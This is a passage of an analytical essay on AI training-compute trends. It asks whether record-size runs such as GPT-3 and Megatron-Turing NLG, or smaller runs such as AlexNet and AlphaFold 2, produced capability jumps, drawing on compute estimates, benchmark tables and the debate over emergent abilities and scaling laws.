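GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Finding this design took little compute. OpenAI estimated that the result in the Google paper took about 8e18 FLOP, and GPT-3 used roughly 40,000 times as much.

The table compares GPT-3 with the main language models of the previous 16 months. Some of the compute figures are rough.

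| Model | Developer and date | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | GPT-3's parameters, relative | GPT-3's compute, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, February 2019 | 1.5 billion | about 2e21 | 117× | about 160× |
| T5-11B | Google, October 2019 | 11 billion | about 3.3e22 | 16× | about 10× |
| Meena | Google, January 2020 | 2.6 billion | above 1e23 | 67× | at most 3× |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft, February 2020 | 17 billion | about 1.6e22 | 10× | about 20× |

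GPT-2's figure is the least certain. OpenAI trained the model on 40 gigabytes of text, or about 10 billion tokens, but didn't say how many passes it made over the text. One pass takes about 9e19 FLOP, and the table assumes 20. T5-11B saw about a trillion tokens, but each token went through only half of the network, so the formula uses 5.5 billion active parameters. Turing-NLG saw about 157 billion tokens.

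The chatbot Meena is the surprising entry among the models that Rahman and colleagues list above 1e23 FLOP. *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* (2022) puts its training data at 40 billion tokens, and one pass through them would take only about 6e20 FLOP. Google must therefore have gone through the data a hundred times or more. Meena was a small model with a very long training run, so judging it by its parameter count would underestimate how much compute it used.

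OpenAI trained large models on relatively few tokens. Brown and colleagues point out that a version of GPT-3 with about 3 billion parameters took roughly as much compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, a Facebook model with 355 million.

### Three trend lines, three verdicts

Sevilla and colleagues fitted several trend lines to models up to early 2022. The table traces three of these lines back about 20 months, to GPT-3's release.

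| Models on the line | Doubling time | Value in late May 2020 (FLOP) | GPT-3 relative to the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models since 2010 | 5.6 months | about 5e21 | about 60× |
| Language models | 4.8 months | about 1e22 | about 30× |
| Large-scale models since late 2015 | 9.9 months | about 2e23 | about 1.6× |

These lines were fitted in hindsight, to data that include GPT-3 and later models. Still, estimation error can't explain 30-fold or 60-fold gaps. GPT-3 was far above the typical language model of its day and even further above the typical notable model, but it was close to the line for very expensive corporate projects.

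The gap also shrinks if we compare GPT-3 only with the largest language models. Epoch AI finds that a single trend in training compute for the ten largest language models at each date rises about tenfold a year from 2017 to 2024. Growth at that rate from T5-11B in October 2019 would have reached 1.3e23 FLOP by late May 2020. GPT-3 used about 2.4 times that amount. On the field record test, GPT-3 used at most three times as much compute as Meena, a gap that estimation error alone could produce.

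It is unclear whether GPT-3 set an overall record for training compute, because the gap between it and AlphaGo Zero is within the error of the estimates. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Alex Lyzhov calculated in 2021 that GPT-3 took 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's 2022 dataset listed AlphaGo Zero as the largest model until August 2021, but by 2024 Epoch AI described GPT-3 as the largest model at the start of the decade. GPT-3 took about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero if AlphaGo Zero took 1.5e23 FLOP, and the same amount if AlphaGo Zero took 3e23.

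AlphaGo Zero cost far more to train than GPT-3. Sevilla and colleagues cite a rough estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3, less than a seventh of the $35 million they cite for AlphaGo Zero.

### GPT-3 against the trend of 2018

Nobody in May 2020 could have used trend lines fitted in 2022. The best-known trend at the time was OpenAI's own from 2018, in which the compute of the largest runs doubled every 3.4 months. Over the 31 months from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3, that trend predicts growth of

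2^(31 / 3.4) ≈ 550 times

If OpenAI's trend had continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run of May 2020 would have used between 8e25 and 1.7e26 FLOP, depending on which estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute is right. GPT-3 used 260 to 520 times less, so it was surprisingly small relative to that trend.

OpenAI had given reasons to expect training compute to keep growing. Most of the earlier growth came because researchers found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. The largest runs in 2018 used hardware that cost only a few million dollars to buy, and many companies were developing specialised chips. Most neural network computing went into running finished models, so companies with many chips for that purpose could switch some to training. But OpenAI also said that cost would eventually limit the trend.

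Cost appears to have quickly become a limit, as Carey had warned. At GPT-3's estimated price per operation, a training run that kept up with OpenAI's trend would have cost between $1.2 billion and $2.4 billion.

Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and argued that compute growth had stalled since OpenAI published its analysis. Sevilla and colleagues objected that both analyses used few models and assumed a single trend. In their larger dataset, compute across all models doubled every 3.7 months from AlexNet to AlphaZero, close to OpenAI's figure. It then doubled every 4.5 months until early 2022. The doubling time for large-scale models lengthened much more, from 3.0 months to 8.7. Lyzhov was therefore right about the largest runs, but compute for ordinary models kept growing almost as fast as before.

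### What GPT-3 could do

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to each task by fine-tuning it on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues tested whether a large enough model could perform tasks without this fine-tuning. In the few-shot setting, they typically gave the model 10 to 100 worked examples in its input, followed by a new problem for it to complete. In the one-shot setting they gave a single example, and in the zero-shot setting only an instruction. The model's parameters never changed during these tests.

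| Test | What it asks for | Best earlier result | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage | 68.0 | 76.2 | 86.4 |
| TriviaQA | Answers to trivia questions | 68.0 | 64.3 | 71.2 |
| SuperGLUE | Eight language-understanding tasks | 89.0 | not reported | 71.8 |
| WiC (part of SuperGLUE) | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 76.1 | not reported | 49.4 |
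| RACE-h | Answers to high-school reading questions | 90.0 | 45.5 | 46.8 |

LAMBADA gives the best evidence of a jump because earlier models provide a trend of score against model size to compare GPT-3 with. Roughly doubling model size, from 8 billion parameters to Turing-NLG's 17 billion, had raised the best score by only 1.5 percentage points. Some researchers concluded that making models ever larger was not the way to make progress. At that rate, a model of GPT-3's size should have gained about 5 points over Turing-NLG, but GPT-3 gained 8 points zero-shot and 18 few-shot.

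Some of that gain came from the new prompt format. A LAMBADA answer is always a single word, but an ordinary language model isn't given this rule and may predict a longer ending. The few-shot examples make the format clear. With these examples, a version of GPT-3 with only 2.7 billion parameters beat Turing-NLG, which was six times larger. The format raised the full GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points but cut the smallest model's by almost 20 percent. So the technique needed a fairly large model, though one much smaller than the full GPT-3 was enough.

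On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat a system that could look up answers in an index of 21 million documents, and it beat a fine-tuned T5-11B by 21 points. On Natural Questions, another test of factual knowledge, GPT-3 scored 29.9 and T5-11B scored 34.5. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 slightly outscored a fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, Google's 2018 model, but was 17 points below the best fine-tuned system. However, GPT-3 was given only 32 examples per task, while BERT-Large was trained on 125,000 in total.

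GPT-3 did poorly on other tasks. It scored 49.4% on WiC, which is about chance, and Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings without success. It almost never reversed the letters of a word correctly. On the reading test QuAC, it scored 13 points below an early baseline. Brown and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's design may explain some of these failures, because it reads text in one direction and can't easily go back to compare two passages.

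OpenAI also asked about 80 people per model to tell real news articles from generated ones. They identified 76 percent correctly for the smallest model, 55 percent for the version with 13 billion parameters and 52 percent for GPT-3. Guessing would give 50 percent. Most of the drop in accuracy had therefore occurred by 13 billion parameters, before the largest run.

GPT-3's benchmark scores may be inflated because some test questions were in its training data. OpenAI tried to remove them, but a bug left some in, and retraining was too expensive. Brown and colleagues therefore rescored GPT-3 on clean questions, meaning those with no detected overlap with the training text. Most scores barely changed, and the LAMBADA score moved by less than half a point. This makes the leak unlikely to explain the main results, though the clean questions could happen to be easier, which would hide its effect.

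### Smooth loss, abrupt scores

A few months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had found a simple relationship between compute and loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and it is lower when the model gives the actual token a higher probability. When developers divide their compute well between model size and data,

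loss ≈ a × C^(−0.05)

where C is training compute and a is a constant. Ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. The relationship is called a power law, and it means that each further cut of 11 percent takes ten times as much compute as the last.

GPT-3 directly tested whether loss would keep following a power law in compute. OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The loss followed the power law for two more orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight deviation. GPT-3 therefore made no jump in loss, and anyone using the power law could have forecast its loss fairly well.

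Many task scores rose smoothly too, but arithmetic didn't:

| Few-shot task | 13 billion parameters | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about half correct | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | about half correct | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | under 10% | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | under 10% | 94.2% |
| Two-digit multiplication | under 10% | 29.2% |

Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems and found only 17, so GPT-3 hadn't simply memorised the answers. It also sometimes failed to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. ANLI, a harder test, requires a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the smaller models scored at chance on it, while GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between chance and the best system on the test's third round.

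The loss formula implies that GPT-3's loss was about 12 percent lower than that of the model with 13 billion parameters. This improvement was modest and predictable, but GPT-3 mostly succeeded at three-digit addition, while the smaller model mostly failed.

### Are abrupt gains real?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected many examples, including GPT-3's arithmetic. If they are right, nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and an unusually large run may produce a jump that its developers didn't expect. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times GPT-3's compute, did better than chance on WiC, where GPT-3 had failed. PaLM also read text in one direction, so GPT-3's failure may have been due to its smaller scale.

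Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that emergent abilities usually seem to appear abruptly because of how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3 percent to 17 percent to 59 percent. When they gave models from the GPT-3 family partial credit for nearly correct answers, the arithmetic scores improved smoothly with size. They also reported that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on a large set of benchmarks appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

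As a rough check, we can treat a three-digit sum as three independent digits. GPT-3's score of 80.2 percent then means that it got each digit right about 93 percent of the time. The model with 13 billion parameters scored under 10 percent, so it got each digit right less than about 46 percent of the time. Scoring by digit makes the improvement look less dramatic, but it is still large. The two models are also 13 times apart in compute, with no model in between, and a fairly gradual curve can look like a sudden jump when we see only two points on it.

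Later work has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models do no better than chance on some tasks until their loss falls below a threshold, even when the metric gives partial credit. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained many copies of small models from different random starting points. On some tasks, each copy either learned the skill or didn't, and the share that learned it rose gradually with model size. If large models behave the same way, a single expensive run could show a real jump even though the odds of success improved smoothly.

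The scoring argument matters less for judging GPT-3 than it may seem. A calculator that gets only most of the digits right is useless, so the all-or-nothing score reflects what a user cares about. The argument does undermine the idea that something discontinuous must have happened inside the model.

### Enthusiasm and disappointment in 2020

Within days of the GPT-3 paper's release, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist called it a disappointing paper, arguing that GPT-3 was mostly a bigger GPT-2. Enthusiasm grew over the summer, after OpenAI gave selected developers access and they began posting demonstrations. Stanford University's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) even dates GPT-3's unveiling to July 2020, two months after the paper. It describes the model's ability to do tasks with few or no examples as "surprising behavior", but notes that specialised systems still beat it on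 some benchmarks.

Researchers were impressed as well. The machine learning conference NeurIPS gave the GPT-3 paper one of its best paper awards in December 2020. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a meeting that researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and elsewhere held in October 2020. Participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came just from scaling up the model and its data, and several expected abilities to keep improving as models grew larger. The meeting is weaker evidence of researchers' views than the award because OpenAI was involved.

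Others thought the excitement had gone too far. In August 2020, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, longtime critics of deep learning, published examples of GPT-3 failing at everyday physical and social reasoning. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that the hype was "way too much". Brown and colleagues had themselves written that GPT-3 struggled with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge, and that scaling up pure text prediction would probably hit limits.

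GPT-3 passes the recognition test despite these doubts. The critics mostly disputed whether it understood anything, and few denied that it wrote much better than earlier models. Still, the negative reactions show that the same results could look like either a breakthrough or an expensive continuation of GPT-2.

### Meena as a control

Meena had passed 1e23 FLOP four months earlier without attracting comparable attention, even though Google claimed it was a large advance. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked human raters whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The full version of Meena, which filtered its replies, averaged 79 percent on the two measures, 23 percentage points above the other chatbots they tested. Humans averaged 86 percent, and the model alone scored 72 percent.

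Outsiders had little chance to check these results. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), from Facebook researchers, calls Meena a "large-scale model of note" but says Google hadn't released the model or the exact wording of its questions to raters. Google's employees also held the test conversations and knew which chatbot they were talking to, and some typed "Hi Meena!"

Meena therefore shows that a training run of this size wasn't enough to win wide recognition. It is an imperfect control, because GPT-3 differed from Meena in more than compute. GPT-3 had 67 times as many parameters and was trained on a much broader range of text, and outside developers could try it on tasks they chose. Google had used Meena's compute to make many passes over the same social media conversations, training a model for a single task.

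## AlexNet and AlphaFold 2, breakthroughs at ordinary compute

Two of the most celebrated results in machine learning came from small training runs. AlexNet, an image classifier by three researchers at the University of Toronto, won the 2012 ImageNet competition after training on two graphics cards made for video games. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, won a 2020 contest with about a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute. A system that flagged unusually large training runs would probably have missed AlphaFold 2, at least if it compared runs across all of AI. The argument that it would also have missed AlexNet is much weaker than people usually assume.

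### AlexNet's training run and result

AlexNet's creators trained it for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards. OpenAI used these details to estimate its training compute at 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, according to the AI news site Synced (2018). A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day, or 8.64e19 operations, so

training compute ≈ 0.0058 × 8.64e19 ≈ 5e17 FLOP

A single A100, the chip Meta used for Llama 2, could do that much computation in a little over an hour at 40 percent utilisation.

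In the competition, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. AlexNet's guesses missed the right answer for 15.3 percent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the second-place entry, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep CNNs*, an online summary of the work. The winning entry averaged the outputs of seven networks, so it took several times more compute than the estimate above, which covers one. But a single network did nearly as well, with an error rate of 17.0 percent on the 2010 competition's photographs, where the best earlier method had 28.2 percent. The work gained recognition quickly, and in March 2013 Google bought the company that AlexNet's three creators had founded.

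### Was AlexNet's compute ordinary?

AlexNet's budget was ordinary, but its compute was high for 2012. The table compares that compute with four trend lines from Sevilla and colleagues. The first two end before AlexNet, so the table extends them to September 2012. The other two start with AlexNet.

| Models on the line | Doubling time | Value in September 2012 (FLOP) | AlexNet relative to the line |
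|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2009 | 21.3 months | about 6e14 | about 800× |
| 1952 to 2011 | 19.6 months | about 4e15 | about 120× |
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months | about 1e16 | about 50× |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 months | about 8e16 | about 6× |

AlexNet was far above any trend line that could have been fitted to earlier models in 2012. It also passes both record tests. In the 2022 version of the database, it used about 8 times as much compute as the largest earlier model, a speech recognition system from 2010, and about 80 times as much as the largest earlier vision model, which came from the same Toronto group four months before. OpenAI started its 2018 chart with AlexNet and included only results that "used a lot of compute for their time". Carey also treated AlexNet as the largest experiment of its year.

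There are good reasons to discount these ratios, though. The database has only two other models from the 18 months before AlexNet, and both were small networks for reading handwritten digits. Their dataset had 60,000 images, compared with 1.2 million in AlexNet's, so the bigger task accounts for much of the 80-fold gap.

AlexNet's overall compute record is doubtful as well. In work first posted in December 2011, a Google team trained a network on images from YouTube using 16,000 processor cores for three days. The 2022 version of the database has no entry for this network. It would have matched AlexNet's compute if each core averaged about 110 million useful operations per second, a small fraction of what a processor core of the time could do.

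An alarm based on the old trend would also have gone off too early, two years before AlexNet. The 2010 speech system used more than 200 times the compute predicted by the 1952 to 2009 trend. It beat all competition on its own task, but few people outside speech recognition would call it a turning point.

AlexNet's z-score is also inconclusive, because it depends on the time window. Among the database's models from within 1.5 years of AlexNet, it scores about 1.0, above the 0.76 threshold for a large-scale model. With a two-year window, it scores only about 0.4, because the window then includes five more models from 2014, most of them much larger than AlexNet. AlexNet never had the large-scale label, since the 2022 rule applied the threshold only after 2016.

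### No visible break around 2010 to 2012

Sevilla and colleagues found no noticeable discontinuity in the level of training compute in 2012, so AlexNet does not appear to have begun a new era in compute. Growth did speed up, from doubling about every 21 months before 2010 to about every 6 months afterwards. The estimated doubling time for the faster period is almost the same whether the period starts in 2010 (5.6 months) or 2012 (5.7 months).

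Detecting a change in growth rate takes years of later data, especially when the data are this scattered. In the 2022 version of the database, training compute for models from 2012 and 2013 ranges from 9e13 to 1.3e18 FLOP, a factor of more than 10,000. AlexNet is near the top of that range, below two models from late 2013.

Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 as the start of the deep learning era, because much of what made AlexNet distinctive already existed:

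- A 2005 paper had spelled out the value of graphics chips for large machine learning models. By 2006, researchers were using them to train convolutional networks, the type AlexNet belongs to, which scan an image with small filters.
- In 2009, researchers at Stanford used graphics chips to train a network with 100 million parameters. AlexNet had 60 million.
- Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland had built networks with up to nine hidden layers, one more than the paper counts for AlexNet. Their networks won a traffic sign recognition contest before AlexNet appeared.
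- Four leading speech recognition groups had already concluded that deep learning would bring major advances in their field.

AlexNet's creators therefore combined large networks and graphics chips, both already known to be useful, with better training techniques and a much larger set of labelled photographs. They needed a lot of compute by the standards of 2012, and they expected faster chips to improve their results. But by 2019, training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute, about 1.1e16 FLOP, which was less than a fifth of what the 2010 speech system had used. As with AlphaGo Zero, the pioneers needed far more compute than people who came later and knew what worked.

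### AlphaFold 2 at CASP14

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. CASP, a contest held every two years, tests how well programs can predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The organisers use proteins whose structures laboratories have recently worked out but not yet published, so entrants can't look up the answers.

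*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2 predicted protein backbones with a median error of 0.96 ångströms at CASP14, the 2020 contest. The next-best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so AlphaFold 2's error was typically less than the width of a carbon atom.

AlphaFold 2's result at CASP in 2020 was well beyond the earlier trend. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* reports that accuracy at CASP improved slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, then rose significantly in 2018 and especially in 2020. *Before and after AlphaFold2* reports that DeepMind's first AlphaFold won in 2018 with a summed score of 68.3, against 48.2 for the runner-up. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the runner-up 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. The two contests'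 totals aren't comparable, but the winner's lead over second place grew from about 40 percent to about 165 percent.

### A hundredth of GPT-3's compute

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 TPU v3 cores for about a week, then fine-tuned it for about four more days. Each chip has two cores and a peak speed of about 123 trillion operations per second. With the hardware method that Epoch AI uses and 40 percent utilisation,

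training compute ≈ 64 chips × 950,400 seconds × 1.23e14 × 0.4 ≈ 3e21 FLOP

At 30 to 50 percent hardware utilisation, training AlphaFold 2 took 2.2e21 to 3.7e21 FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3.15e23 FLOP, so the usual claim that AlphaFold 2 used about a hundredth as much is right.

That figure covers one training run, but DeepMind's contest entry used several. DeepMind trained an initial network to produce extra training data, then trained five final models and chose the most confident prediction for each protein. Six full runs would take about 1.8e22 FLOP, or about a seventeenth of GPT-3's compute. This is probably an overestimate, because some of the models may have shared part of their training.

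A single training run of AlphaFold 2 used somewhat less compute than the trend for notable models and far less than the overall record. The trend line for models since 2010 had reached about 5e21 FLOP when CASP14 began in May 2020.

### Would an alarm for protein models have sounded?

AlphaFold 2 used an unusually large amount of compute for a protein model. The 2022 version of the database lists the first AlphaFold at about 1e20 FLOP, a thirtieth of AlphaFold 2's compute. The largest earlier protein model it lists is ProGen, which Salesforce published in March 2020 and trained with about 2.7e20 FLOP. AlphaFold 2 used about 11 times as much, a gap too large for ordinary estimation error to explain. A system for detecting record training runs in protein modelling would probably have flagged it.

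An alarm that allowed for the usual growth in training compute might not have gone off for AlphaFold 2. The compute used for DeepMind's contest entries rose 30-fold in two years, or 5.5-fold a year, almost exactly the rate for frontier models in general.

The field's trend before AlphaFold 2 is poorly documented, so it is hard to say which alarm is more reasonable. Epoch AI searched the literature systematically only for biology models published since 2020, and has compute estimates for 163 of its 361 models. It argues that it probably hasn't missed any model far above the trend, because expensive models attract attention. That is plausible, but a missed model of moderate size from 2019 could still reduce the 11-fold gap considerably.

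The comparison group matters here too. Epoch AI separates protein language models, which learn to generate or fill in sequences, from specialised models such as AlphaFold. The largest protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the largest specialised ones. ProGen is a language model, so AlphaFold 2 stands out even more among specialised models alone. An alarm covering the whole field would have sounded again in May 2021 for ProtT5-XXL, a protein language model that used about 25 times as much compute as AlphaFold 2 but brought no comparable advance in predicting structures.

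### What made AlphaFold 2 better

AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on evolutionary data. Related species have slightly different versions of the same protein. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes too, so positions that change together are probably close to each other. AlphaFold 2 finds these positions by lining up related sequences from large databases. Its accuracy falls substantially with fewer than about 30 sequences, and having more than about 100 helps only a little.

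Earlier programs, including the first AlphaFold, also used these alignments, so the alignments alone can't explain the gain. The first AlphaFold used a convolutional network to predict the distances between amino acids, and a separate procedure then adjusted a model of the protein to fit those predictions. *Deep Learning-Based Advances in Protein Structure Prediction* reports that this version was trained on 29,427 proteins.

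Jumper and colleagues replaced this with a single network that outputs the position of every atom other than hydrogen. It works in two stages:

1. The first stage keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another for the relationship between every pair of amino acids. Each of its 48 blocks updates both tables and passes information between them. To update the relationship between amino acids A and B, it uses what it has inferred about A and C and about B and C. This favours distances that can exist together in three dimensions.
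2. The second stage treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves and rotates them into place. It then feeds the result back through the whole network to refine it.

DeepMind also trained AlphaFold 2 on its own predictions. An initial network predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences with no known structure, and DeepMind kept the high-confidence predictions. It then trained a new network from scratch, with 75 percent of the examples drawn from these predictions and 25 percent from known structures. To stop the new network from reproducing the earlier answers, DeepMind showed it cropped proteins and smaller sets of related sequences.

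Like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaFold 2 generated some of its own training data, but it used much less compute to do so. DeepMind's later public code takes about one GPU-minute per prediction, so 350,000 predictions would take about 240 GPU-days, compared with about 700 chip-days for one training run.

Jumper and colleagues removed components of AlphaFold 2 one at a time and found that many of them contributed to its accuracy. Training on predicted structures helped considerably, but the network was already highly accurate when trained only on real ones. The design of the network therefore seems to have mattered most. A rival group at the University of Washington soon provided more evidence for this. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* describes the group's own network, which used related ideas and approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The paper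 also calls DeepMind's predictions "remarkably accurate". The group had come second at CASP14, so its opinion is good evidence that experts recognised the jump at the time.

### What the two cases share

Both teams worked on well-defined problems, and outside organisations scored their answers on examples the teams hadn't seen. Both also had excellent datasets. ImageNet provided 1.2 million labelled photographs, and laboratories had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins. Each team found a method that learned much more from the data than earlier methods had. AlexNet's was mostly a new combination of known techniques.

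A good problem and a good dataset weren't enough to produce a breakthrough. CASP has run since 1994, and its entrants could learn from a growing public archive of protein structures, yet progress was slow for two decades. AlexNet and AlphaFold 2 are also successes picked in hindsight, and many other fields have contests and good data without a comparable jump.

The datasets also took far more effort than the training runs. Jumper and colleagues write that determining one protein structure takes months to years of painstaking work. Even at three months each, 100,000 structures would take 25,000 years of laboratory work, none of which counts towards AlphaFold 2's training compute.

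## Megatron-Turing NLG and Chinchilla, when a record run changed little

In October 2021, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. Its training run was the largest on record, but the model only narrowly beat GPT-3 on most tests. Five months later, DeepMind published Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and used about two-thirds as much training compute as Megatron-Turing NLG. Chinchilla did better on four of the five tests that allow a fair comparison.

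Microsoft's announcement, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, calls the model the largest and most powerful "monolithic" transformer language model to date. A monolithic, or dense, model uses its whole network for every token. The word "monolithic" was needed because other developers had already built models that had more parameters but used only part of the network for each token.

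### A record run below the trend

Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, describe the training data. The developers assembled 339 billion tokens from 15 collections of web pages, books, news, code and scientific text, and trained the model on 270 billion of them. The usual formula gives

training compute ≈ 6 × 5.3e11 × 2.7e11 ≈ 8.6e23 FLOP

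A commenter in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *NVIDIA and Microsoft releases 530B parameter transformer*, used the hardware figures instead and got 1.17e24 FLOP, which is 36 percent higher. Most of the difference probably arises because developers of large models often save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. This extra forward pass raises the computation from six operations per parameter per token to eight, and the hardware figures imply 8.1.

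The 2022 version of the database lists Megatron-Turing NLG at about four times AlphaGo Zero's compute, which fits the higher estimate. Megatron-Turing NLG also used 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3 when both are calculated with the same formula. Jurassic-1, which the Israeli company AI21 Labs released in August 2021, was about the same size as GPT-3. The sizes and token counts of all three language models are public, so Megatron-Turing NLG almost certainly set a real record, both overall and among language models.

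Megatron-Turing NLG was not an outlier from the frontier trend, though. If the compute of the largest run had grown fourfold a year from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP, it would have reached 2.0e24 FLOP by October 2021, or 2.7e24 at fivefold growth. Megatron-Turing NLG used about a third to a half of those amounts. Epoch AI describes it as close to the extrapolated line, which is fair on a chart that covers many orders of magnitude.

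The trend lines from Sevilla and colleagues show a similar pattern. The table uses the lower compute estimate because it comes from the same formula as the estimate for GPT-3.

| Models on the line | Value in October 2021 (FLOP) | Megatron-Turing NLG relative to the line | GPT-3 relative to the line in May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models since 2010 | about 4e22 | about 23× | about 60× |
| Language models | about 1e23 | about 8× | about 30× |
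| Large-scale models since late 2015 | about 6e23 | about 1.4× | about 1.6× |

Megatron-Turing NLG still used far more training compute than the typical model, but its lead was smaller than GPT-3's had been, because the compute used by typical models had grown faster than the record.

### Small gains over GPT-3

Smith and colleagues compared the two models on the same tasks. These are the few-shot scores, in percent:

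| Test | What it asks for | GPT-3 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage | 86.4 | 87.2 | 0.8 |
| PIQA | The better way to do a physical task | 82.3 | 83.2 | 0.9 |
| RACE-h | Answers to high-school reading questions | 46.8 | 47.9 | 1.1 |
| Winogrande | What an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 77.7 | 78.9 | 1.2 |
| HellaSwag | The most likely next event | 79.3 | 82.4 | 3.1 |
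| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 55.3 | 58.5 | 3.2 |
| ANLI, round 2 | Whether one sentence follows from another | 34.0 | 39.6 | 5.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes or no answers about a text | 77.5 | 84.8 | 7.3 |

(GPT-3's WiC score is higher here than the 49.4 percent OpenAI reported for its main comparison, probably because the two figures come from different sets of questions.)

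Megatron-Turing NLG's median gain over GPT-3, after 16 months, was about 2 points, which is progress but hardly a jump. On LAMBADA, GPT-3 had beaten the previous best model by 18 points, and Megatron-Turing NLG added less than one. It improved more on BoolQ and ANLI, and on ANLI it scored clearly above chance, which GPT-3 had not.

The extra compute gave little reason to expect a much larger improvement. Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, 2.7 times as much compute lowers a model's loss by about 5 percent. GPT-3 had used about 160 times as much compute as GPT-2, so it was far more likely to impress people.

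The reception matched the scores. The LessWrong commenter who estimated the compute saw little novelty and thought the model was mainly a way for Nvidia to show off its hardware. That commenter claimed no professional background in machine learning, but the paper lends this view some support by beginning with the engineering. Training needed more than 10 terabytes of memory just for the parameters and related values, so each copy of the model had to be spread over 280 GPUs. VentureBeat (2021) grouped the model with Jurassic-1 and several large Asian models as academically impressive but expensive. Import AI (2021), a newsletter, found it odd that Microsoft's announcement mentioned neither GPT-3 nor OpenAI, Microsoft's partner.

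Outsiders also could not try the model when it came out. Smith and colleagues advised against deploying it as it was, because it had picked up social biases, most strongly about ethnicity, and they had not tried to reduce them. Much of the enthusiasm for GPT-3 had come from developers posting their own demonstrations, and Megatron-Turing NLG had no such demonstrations.

### How to split a fixed budget

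Microsoft presented the model's training on fewer tokens than earlier models as a strength, taking it as a sign that larger models learn faster. A LessWrong commenter said that the supply of text hardly limited such models, because developers already had more than they could afford to use.

Both views fitted the advice of the time. A developer usually knows the compute budget in advance from the number of chips and the time available. On a fixed budget, doubling the parameters means halving the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any extra compute to enlarge the model. They advised a developer with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Most developers of very large models therefore stayed near GPT-3's 300 billion tokens and kept adding parameters.

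Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reopened the question at DeepMind. They wanted the number of parameters N and tokens D that give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute C. They trained more than 400 models and estimated the answer in three ways:

1. They took models of fixed sizes, from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, and trained each for four different lengths. For every level of compute, they then looked up which model had reached the lowest loss.
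2. They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6e18 to 3e21 FLOP, and spent each one on models of many sizes. Loss was high for models that were too small and for models that were too large, with a clear minimum in between. That minimum gives the best size for the budget.
3. They fitted a formula to the losses from both sets of runs:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

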